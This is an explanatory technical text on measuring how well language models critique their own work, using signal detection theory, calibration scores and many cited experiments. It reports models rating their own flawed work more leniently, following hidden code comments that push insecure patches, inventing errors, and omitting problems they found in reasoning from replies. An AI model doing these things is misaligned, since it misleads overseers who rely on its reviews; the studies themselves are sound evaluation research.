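To get a flag's likelihood ratio, divide how often the model raises it when the error is present by how often it raises it when the error is absent. A reader who sees the flag should multiply the odds that the error is present by this ratio. If a model warns about arithmetic slips in 95% of the answers that contain one and 94% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.01, and the reader learns almost nothing from the warning. If the model claims that a particular multiplication is wrong in 60% of the answers where it is wrong and 2% of those where it is right, the ratio is 30.

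For verdicts, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. When eight open models judged their own answers in a study by Samanta and colleagues, their pooled ratio was about 3.

For written flags, the denominator (how often the model would write the same flag about an answer without the error) is harder to measure, because a model rarely words the same objection twice. An evaluator can instead use a *swap test*, attaching the flag to an answer without the error and checking whether it still fits. If the flags fit other answers as often as they fit their own, the ratio is near 1 and the model is hedging.

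Swapping in an answer to a different question would make even a vague critique look specific, because a complaint about gift bags obviously won't fit a logic puzzle. A more demanding test swaps in another answer by the same model to the same question, with different errors or none. The person or model judging the fit shouldn't know which answer the critique was written about.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran a swap test on GPT-4's reviews of other people's scientific papers. They measured the share of GPT-4's comments that matched those of an individual human reviewer of the same paper. For journals in the Nature family, the share was 30.85%, and it fell to 0.43% when they shuffled the reviews among papers from the same journal and category. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it fell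 from 39.23% to 3.91%.

GPT-4's reviews were clearly not generic, though its conference reviews transferred better to other papers than its journal reviews did. One reason may be that the conference covers a single field, where many papers attract the same complaints. For example, GPT-4 was about twice as likely as human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets.

A swap test can't show that a flag is true. GPT-3.5's complaint about the 0.75 bags per guest would pass because it would fit few other answers, but GPT-3.5 invented it. Agreement with a human reviewer doesn't prove that a paper has the flaw either.

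A judge can instead rate how specific a critique is, which takes fewer resources. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) uses a five-point scale for feedback on students' essays, where the lowest score means the feedback "could fit almost any essay". The judge is told to ignore whether the feedback is correct, so this method also separates specificity from truth.

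When an answer improves after a critique, evaluators can also check whether a generic or mismatched critique would have helped as much. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tried this with small code models and 40 programming tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve. The models retried the tasks with information about the errors that tests had found in their failed programs. They passed the visible tests on 10 tasks with the real information and on 12 with a placebo that kept the format but removed the content. İşcan also trained the models on error information. Training on the real information led to 8 successes, the same as no training, while training on information paired with the wrong tasks led to 10.

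These numbers are too small to show that error content is useless, and İşcan doesn't claim that. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In a related experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that generic diagnostic bullet points could not replace evidence from running the code.

In the teacher-and-student experiment described above, the specific critiques helped, but less than the overall gain suggests. Training on rewrites guided by the critiques and reference answers raised the student's average score by 4.57 points over ordinary training. When the researchers replaced both with generic feedback, the score fell by only 1.46 points, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on identifying specific errors.

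### Blanket suspicion

Clean controls, such as the correct modules in Mahmud's hardware test, reveal when a reviewer rejects nearly everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly recommends that tests of people who check AI-assisted work include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, and count how many of the true statements people wrongly change.

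*Signal detection theory* combines hits and false alarms to separate a reviewer's sensitivity from its threshold. In this theory, each answer gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of an error. Wrong answers tend to give more evidence than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an answer when the evidence passes the threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate:

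$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups of answers, in units of their spread. It is 0 for a reviewer that can't tell them apart. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative $c$ means the reviewer objects readily, and a positive $c$ means it needs more evidence to object.

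A reviewer that rejects 90% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones has a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −1.28.

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers before calculating each rate.

In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 rejected fewer correct modules but missed more bugs after Mahmud asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Its $c$ rose from −1.16 to −0.24 and its $d'$ from 1.9 to 2.2, so the change was mostly that it objected less readily.

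### Self-critique on olympiad problems

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared self-critique with review by another model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, attempted 100 olympiad maths problems once each and got 52 right. Gemini and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then separately reviewed these answers without seeing the correct ones. All the problems had numerical answers, so a program could grade them without a judge model.

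| | Gemini reviewing its own answers | gpt-oss-20b reviewing Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Precision | 69% | 96% |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 2.5 | 29 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.45 | 2.2 |
| Threshold ($c$) | −0.33 | +0.96 |

Gemini's $d'$ is $z(85.4\%) - z(34.6\%) = 1.05 - (-0.40) = 1.45$. For gpt-oss-20b, it is $z(56.3\%) - z(1.9\%) = 0.16 - (-2.07)$, or about 2.2.

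Gemini caught more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b, but according to these estimates it was worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. With a threshold high enough that it rejected only 2% of correct answers, the theory predicts it would have caught about 27% of the wrong ones, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b.

The difference in $d'$ is less certain than the difference in threshold. The higher figure depends heavily on a single false alarm, and the log-linear correction narrows the gap to 1.41 against 2.06. A rough calculation that treats the four rates as independent puts the gap's standard error at about 0.5, so chance could explain it. The difference in false alarms is much more certain. Gemini rejected 17 of its correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b never rejected a correct answer that Gemini accepted.

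Tanveer also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two wrong answers and no correct ones, so its precision was 100%. With the correction, its $d'$ is about 0.7 and its $c$ about 2.0, meaning it had little ability to find errors and almost never objected. In one case it restated a wrong solution in fluent prose and declared it correct.

After each rejection, Gemini received the critique and had one chance to revise its answer.

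| Result of the rejection | Gemini's own critique | gpt-oss-20b's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became correct | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| Correct answer became wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |

Self-critique raised final accuracy from 52% to 58%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Review by gpt-oss-20b raised it to 64%, a statistically significant gain. The difference between the two reviewers' final accuracies isn't significant.

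Self-critique did little harm only because Gemini didn't act on most of its false alarms. It returned the same correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three. If it had changed to a wrong answer in all 18, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below its accuracy without review. So a small drop in accuracy after revision is poor evidence that the critiques were sound.

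One of the three harmful critiques shows how convincing an invented flag can look. Gemini had correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through sets of three points. In its critique, it wrote that the 17 sets would not always form different circles and cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem. Gemini then changed the answer to 7.

It is hard to know how far these results apply because the study has only one model reviewing itself and one competent outside reviewer. Gemini, like Haiku in Dong's study, may be a weaker reviewer in general. Testing this would require gpt-oss-20b to review its own answers as well, and Gemini to review gpt-oss-20b's.

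Both reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. They might therefore have been unable to see an early error, or might have objected to a step whose justification had been cut. This restriction may have affected the two reviewers differently.

Another 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable because they hit a usage limit, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only lower the measured hit rate. It could also hide false alarms, though probably not many. Even if all 16 unreadable reviews were of correct answers, gpt-oss-20b would have rejected only 1 of the other 36 correct answers.

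Most importantly, Tanveer scored Gemini's verdicts, not the errors named in its critiques. Gemini may have based some of its 41 correct rejections on errors it invented. Only nine of those rejections led to a correct answer, but that doesn't show how many of the critiques were accurate, because a model can receive an accurate critique and still fail to fix the problem. The study is strong evidence about how readily Gemini objected to its own work, but weaker evidence about whether it found the errors.

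Samanta and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. Their pooled rates give a similar $d'$ of about 1.4 but a $c$ close to 0, so self-critique evidently doesn't always involve a low threshold.

### When clean controls show the opposite problem

Models that aren't asked to look for errors may object too rarely. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice false or missing assumptions in a user's request for a recommendation. Pointing these out means criticizing the user's work without being asked.

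In one example, the user wants brunch on Sunday and asks for alternatives to a restaurant called First Watch, saying it is closed that day. The data given to the model show that First Watch is open on Sundays from 7:00 to 14:30. In the matching clean request, the user asks the model to confirm that the restaurant will be open.

Eleven models answered 400 such pairs, giving 4,400 responses to each kind of request. They noticed the problem in 2,176 responses to faulty requests (49.45%) and wrongly reported one in 24 responses to clean requests (0.55%). In 2,158 of the 4,400 response pairs, the model objected to the faulty request and accepted the clean one, so blanket suspicion can't explain the hits. The pooled rates give a $d'$ of about 2.5 and a $c$ of about 1.3, although they combine strong models with two Llama models that detected far fewer problems.

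The low hit rate came partly from models leaving out problems they had identified. For seven models, the researchers could also read the reasoning that preceded the final reply. The reply didn't mention the problem 27% of the time when the reasoning had identified a faulty assumption, and 73% of the time when it had identified that essential information was missing. A model's hit rate can therefore depend on whether the evaluator scores its reasoning or only its reply.

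### What moves the threshold

A reviewer's threshold can shift even when the work under review stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations that another assistant had supposedly made. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the customer reviews shown to the model always contained the evidence to tell which. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work, which was absent, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a detailed walkthrough that also claimed to have double-checked the criterion that the faulty recommendation broke.

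The table gives the pooled results when the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they described.

| Account of the work | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with a claimed double-check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

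As reviewers, the models were less likely to accept an answer when it came with a long account of careful checking. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, entirely because they rejected more correct work.

In 98% of the hits, the model named the criterion that the recommendation broke. In a task with three criteria, a random choice would be right only a third of the time, so the hits weren't lucky.

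The finding that $d'$ barely changed calls for caution because the hit rate was almost at its maximum. Giving a detailed account instead of none eliminated about four misses in 285 judgements, and once there were no misses, the value of $d'$ depended on the log-linear correction. The errors were also easy to find, and a misleading account might still hide harder ones.

Rejection rates differed a great deal between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the claimed double-check. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

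About 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. When the researchers labelled the reviews, that complaint disappeared and false alarms fell for every model. But for the three models other than Claude, false alarms still rose as the accounts became more detailed. Some of these models treated a criterion as violated if no customer review confirmed that it was met.

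Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since the longest account didn't produce the most false alarms in Qwen. A model critiquing its own work often has its own long reasoning in context, so a similar effect might occur there, but this experiment didn't test that.

Evaluators can't assume that every setting changes only the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature also changed sensitivity, because a different temperature produces different answers to judge.

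### Scoring the confidence in a flag

A model can also state how likely each of its flags is to be correct. An evaluator labels each flag as grounded or not, then scores the stated probabilities for calibration and ranking.

Suppose a model makes five flags. Three are grounded, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%. Two are invented, with confidence of 70% and 30%. The average confidence is 66%, and 60% of the flags are grounded, so the model is slightly overconfident. With more flags, the evaluator would group them by confidence and make the same comparison in each group. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the *expected calibration error*.

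The *Brier score* measures the error of each individual confidence:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a grounded flag and 0 otherwise. The five flags score 0.158, and lower is better. Stating 60% confidence for every flag would score 0.24.

To score the ranking, the evaluator compares every grounded flag with every invented one. In five of the six pairs, the grounded flag has the higher confidence. This share, 0.83, is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help in choosing which flags to check first, and 1 means every grounded flag has higher confidence than every invented one.

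A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of models that moderate online content, finds that rescaling confidence scores improves calibration without changing their order. A model that ranks an invented flag above a grounded one will therefore still do so after rescaling.

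If a model gives its confidence only for the errors it flags, an evaluator can't tell how it judged the errors it didn't flag. The evaluator can instead ask for the probability that each step is wrong. In the school-trip answer, a model that gave step 9 a 2% chance of being wrong would be penalised for missing the discount error. The evaluator could then count a step as flagged whenever its probability exceeds some cutoff, and recalculate the hit and false-alarm rates at several cutoffs to see how well the model separates faulty steps from sound ones.

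Most evidence about stated confidence concerns ordinary claims and answers, not flags. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), models gave a confidence for each claim in biographies they had written. Their average confidence was 92% for claims the evidence supported and 83% for claims it contradicted. Confidence separated the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.88) but was still far too high for the false claims. There were only five false claims, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

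Models also use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's confidence ratings when it could choose any whole number from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 were somewhat more informative for all seven models tested. This change is easy to try with flags, but the result may not carry over.

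For some reviewers, confidence may not help identify false alarms at all. When Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected correct restaurant recommendations, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted them. Gemma 3 27B was 15.7 points less confident in its false alarms than in its correct acceptances. Someone sorting through rejections would also want to compare confidence in false alarms with confidence in justified rejections.

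### The dispute over meta-d′

Psychologists have a more elaborate measure, *meta-d′*, for judging how well people monitor their own decisions. In a typical experiment, a person says whether a faint light appeared and then how sure they are. $d'$ measures how well the person tells trials with a light from trials without one. *Meta-d′* is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings.

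Dividing meta-d′ by $d'$ gives an efficiency ratio. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information available to the decision. The ratio should allow a fair comparison between people, or models, of different ability, but the paper notes that recent work has challenged whether it is independent of ability and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

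Cacioli's more basic objection is that meta-d′ needs a decision between two alternatives, such as "light" or "no light", followed by a confidence rating. A model that writes a free-form answer to a factual question makes no such decision, so there is no separate $d'$ to compare with meta-d′.

Researchers can make the calculation possible by treating correct and incorrect answers as the two alternatives, and confidence as the response. But then both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which pushes their ratio towards 1. In Cacioli's data, the remaining differences between models almost exactly followed how unevenly confidence was spread among correct and incorrect answers. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it for this reason.

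Dai and Wang use meta-d′ for models' confidence in their answers. They define both $d'$ and meta-d′ from how often confidence exceeds a threshold for correct and incorrect answers, the kind of construction Cacioli criticises. Their ratios range from 0.62 to 0.92 on the standard scale rather than all being close to 1, so the measure detects some difference between models, though it is less clear that the difference is in efficiency. Their AUROC figures are a safer basis for comparing models' confidence.

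Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct}; \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and $H$ here is the entropy of correctness, or how uncertain correctness is before the confidence is known. The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it gives complete information. It doesn't require a two-way decision or assume normal curves. For four small open models answering trivia questions, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. It ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, a simpler measure that would have led to the same conclusions.

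Despite this objection, meta-d′ remains usable for some kinds of self-critique. If a model must accept or reject an answer and then rate its confidence in that verdict, it makes a two-way decision about something that is either right or wrong. Free-form flags are different because there is no natural list of the objections the model considered and rejected. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that measures based on signal detection are harder to extend to open-ended text. For flags, AUROC and the Brier score are easier to interpret.

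All of these measures depend on correct labels. Cacioli's first marking program wrongly failed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it didn't recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. After Cacioli fixed the marking, that pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. An evaluator who mislabels grounded flags as invented could be misled in the same way, because a confident, correct flag would look like overconfidence.

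## How the request for review changes what the model flags

A model may accept a wrong answer under one self-critique prompt and reject the same answer under another. The evaluator's choice of prompt affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with a *role*. The user role marks what a person wrote, the assistant role marks the model's own replies, and other roles mark a developer's instructions or a tool's output. To get a review of the school-trip answer, an evaluator could ask the model to work out the cost and check its work in the same reply. They could also ask for the review in a later message, with the answer still in the conversation under the assistant role. Or they could paste the answer into a user message in a new conversation, where nothing marks it as the model's work.

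The evaluator also chooses how to word the request. "Is this answer correct?" allows a yes or a no, while "Find the errors in this answer" implies that there are some. The evaluator can tell the model who wrote the answer, truthfully or not.

If a new request produces more flags on wrong answers, either sensitivity or the threshold may have changed. Suppose the hit rate rises from 40% to 70%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, $d'$ rises from 1.0 to 1.8. But if the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 31%, $d'$ stays at 1.0, and only the threshold has moved. Some of the best-known experiments on this question included no correct answers, so their results fit either case.

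### Same reply, later message or fresh conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how an action's position in a conversation affects the way ten models rate it. They define *self-attribution bias* as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the prompt implies that the action is its own. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the other two conditions, the model rated the action either in the same reply that contained it or in its next reply, after a follow-up question.

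In one experiment, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve. They used the benchmark's tests to check whether each patch worked, and the models rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale.

The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is how often a passing patch is rated higher than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later message and 0.89 in the same reply. It therefore ranked about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs in the wrong order.

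General leniency can't explain the drop in AUROC, because adding the same amount to all the ratings would leave their order unchanged. GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Under signal detection theory's assumption of normal distributions, these AUROC values correspond to a fall in $d'$ from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. This is good evidence that position can affect how well a model recognizes failing patches, as well as its threshold for flagging them. But the three AUROC values come from one model's patches, and they are based only on ratings, so they don't show whether GPT-5 could say what was wrong.

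The problem nearly disappeared when the reviewer hadn't written the code. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two layouts, as if they were its own, and scored 0.99 in both. A developer who tested a self-reviewing system on a fixed set of someone else's patches would have missed the weakness. That comparison changes both the reviewer and the author, but Khullar and colleagues also varied which model wrote and which reviewed, and ratings rose most when a model reviewed its own work.

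Naming the author had little effect when the researchers presented insecure patches in a fresh conversation. A model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between patches attributed to itself and patches attributed to someone else. Stated authorship mattered more in *Who Flips?* (2026). Seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when told that a counterargument was their own earlier output, although that label applied to the counterargument and not to the work under review.

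Giving Claude Sonnet 4 larger reasoning budgets when it rated insecure code didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

The other tests in *Self-Attribution Bias* provide less evidence about recognition. For one test, the researchers hid comments in the code to encourage insecure changes, then kept only the patches in which the model had followed those comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout implied that the model had written it. But every patch in this test was insecure, so the model might also have approved more safe patches under the same layout.

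The direction of the bias also varied, and placing a text in the model's own reply didn't always make the model lenient towards it. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful when the layout implied that they had written them. Gemma 3 27B's ratings rose by 2.4 points. The paper's text describes the shifts on essays as mostly self-favouring, which is hard to reconcile with its table of results.

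### Identical errors in different messages

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in a user message. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes in long maths solutions. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the correct answer, and defined a *self-correction blind spot*:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

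On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was 97% (1 − 1.9/65.2). The average blind spot across 14 older open models, none of them in a reasoning mode, was 64.5%.

Neither condition asked for a review. When the error was in its own reply, the model continued writing and could stop there, but when the error was in a user message, it had to respond. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between finishing a reply and answering someone else, rather than the model's leniency towards its own work.

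The effect of the word "Wait" fits this explanation. When Tsui added it after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school maths problems, mean accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% the models reached when the error was in a user message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 60%.

The benchmark results are not enough to conclude that "Wait" helps models recognise errors. Every item contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. They also cover only final answers, not whether the model flagged an error.

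When Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected (on-policy) errors again, this time in a user message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, though some of the successes may just be lucky second attempts. Many of the problems were also hard, so the comparison with planted errors is uneven, but moving a model's real errors to a user message evidently helped much less than the 64.5% figure might suggest.

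Tsui also looked for the cause, and found that words such as "Wait" and "However" were rare in several datasets used to train ordinary chat models but common in datasets generated by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model datasets cut its blind spot by 76%. In another experiment, Tsui calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two message positions, and used it to push the model towards the state it was in when the error came from a user. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the model in this direction, so the word seems to work in another way.

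### Asking for an audit of a relabelled claim

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), unlike Tsui, explicitly asked for a review and checked whether the model named the error. They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and kept 30 tasks per setting in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any intermediate result that looked wrong. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, a calculator's output, or a system message labelled as memory.

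A judge model counted a reply as a success only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the external copies significantly increased the success rate, with the best copy adding 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The table shows some of the results, with the strongest condition for each model.

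| Model and task | Error named, claim only in the model's reasoning | Error named, best external copy | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | User message |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 87% | Memory |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 70% | Memory |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | User message or memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 90% | Memory |

An external copy of the claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers tested whether a reminder was enough. Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. Setting the claim apart with a plain tag, without giving it a new role, raised the rate to 40%. Putting it in a system message raised the rate to 30% when the label was a nonsense word and to 70% when the label was "memory". These controls suggest that the wording around the claim matters at least as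 much as role labels, to which the paper largely attributes the failure to flag errors.

The models often worked around the error without mentioning it. In the maths baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of tasks but named the error in 17%. Llama-3.3-70B gave the right answer in 70% and never named the error. With the memory copy, Llama named the error in 87% of tasks but gave the right final answer in only 57%. The drop from 70% could be due to chance, but accuracy clearly didn't rise in step with the flags.

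Chen, Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test correct claims. They expect few false alarms because models adopted a false claim from an external message at most 3.3% of the time. But a model that rejected every external claim would also adopt no false ones, and it would score 100% on naming errors. The result is compatible with better recognition of errors, a lower threshold for flagging them, or both. Copying correct intermediate results into the same messages and counting how many the model called wrong could settle the question. Chen and colleagues used a similar clean control in *RPCBench*.

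### A separate session for review

Placing a model's work in a fresh conversation is easy in ordinary use. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is the source of the comparison mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same whether it reviewed in the same conversation or a new one. The experiment also included two other conditions that help separate the effect of a new conversation from that of a second look.

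Claude had written 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It reviewed each piece once in the original conversation, then again with its first review still visible. It also reviewed each piece in a fresh conversation, either with the original request or with only the piece.

| Review | Findings per piece | Precision | Hit rate over errors | F1 |
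|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, piece only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, first review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation with the request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing the piece alone in a fresh conversation was significantly better than a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004 after correction), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives. That result relied on the first of three runs, in which the fresh review had an F1 of 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

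Song included no error-free pieces, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, but Song counted findings that matched no planted error. The fresh review reported fewer findings than the second same-conversation review and matched more errors, so its advantage doesn't come from reporting more.

Language may have affected the result, because the reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and those in fresh conversations were in English. The answer key was in Korean and the scoring relied partly on shared keywords, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

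These modest results are compatible with the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found for GPT-5, because Song planted the errors, while Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when a model rated work it had actually produced. A separate session might help more with errors the model made itself, but Song's experiment can't show whether it does.

### Open questions and requests for faults

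Some requests make models object too much. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. The models had not written the programs. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, while the fullest also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the answer key. The check was needed because the original tests for the largest set of programs had never run. Farrag first checked the programs with stronger tests, then compared disputed cases with the written requirements. The table gives average rates, and $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from them.

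| Study and answer key | Request | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | Verdict only | 88.5% | 41.9% | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| Jin and Chen | Verdict, explanation and fix | 92.1% | 60.7% | 1.14 | −0.84 |
| Farrag, stronger tests | Verdict only | 99.0% | 10.6% | 3.57 | −0.54 |
| Farrag, stronger tests | Verdict, explanation and fix | 99.2% | 16.0% | 3.40 | −0.71 |
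| Farrag, disputed cases checked | Verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4.11 | −0.27 |
| Farrag, disputed cases checked | Verdict, explanation and fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 3.97 | −0.42 |

In every comparison, asking for an explanation and a fix lowered the threshold without improving sensitivity. The effect was only 2.2 percentage points in Farrag's final results. Many of the apparent false alarms were real errors. In one check, Farrag confirmed 39 further defects in supposedly correct programs, and in 29 of these cases at least one model that rejected the program had named the defect. This check concentrated on programs that the models had rejected, so it could have missed errors in programs they accepted, which would make the models look more accurate than they were.

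When models given the longer request correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to judge models, and 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, the longer request would produce about nine working fixes and two extra false rejections. The extra rejections may be acceptable, because a verdict alone gives an overseer no specific error to check.

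These prompts asked for the verdict first, but Mahmud found that some reviewers made fewer false rejections when asked to give reasons before the verdict.

A vague challenge can also make a model abandon correct answers. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", while some other models abandoned none. The paper suggests that stronger models are more vulnerable to this challenge, but 20 answers per model is weak support for a general trend. GPT-5.2 abandoned no correct answers when given a critique of the reasoning that didn't tell it that it had been wrong.

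General warnings don't always produce more flags. When Chen, Su and colleagues replaced their audit request with a warning that Qwen2.5-72B's previous thoughts might contain errors, the share of tasks in which the model named the planted error fell from 17% to 3%. A warning about wrong arithmetic reduced the share to zero. Asking the model to point out any wrong value "by name" doubled it from 17% to 33%, but that is only five more of the 30 tasks. Telling a model what a flag should contain may therefore work better than telling it to be suspicious, but again nobody measured the false alarms.

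### Why findings of leniency and harshness conflict

Studies that call self-critique too lenient often count missed errors, while those that call it too harsh often count correct answers that were rejected. A reviewer that has trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones can make many mistakes of both kinds. Samanta and colleagues found this in all eight models they tested on reviewing their own answers.

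The choice of test items can determine which problem a study finds, and several studies included no correct work.

| Study | Work under review | Correct work included? |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, code correctness | The model's own patches, and other models' | Yes |
| Tsui | Mostly planted errors | No |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | Planted errors in the model's reasoning | No |
| Song | The model's own documents with planted errors | No, but unmatched findings were counted |
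| Jin and Chen; Farrag | Programs the models had not written | Yes |
| *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, "Are you sure?" test | The model's own answers | Only correct answers |

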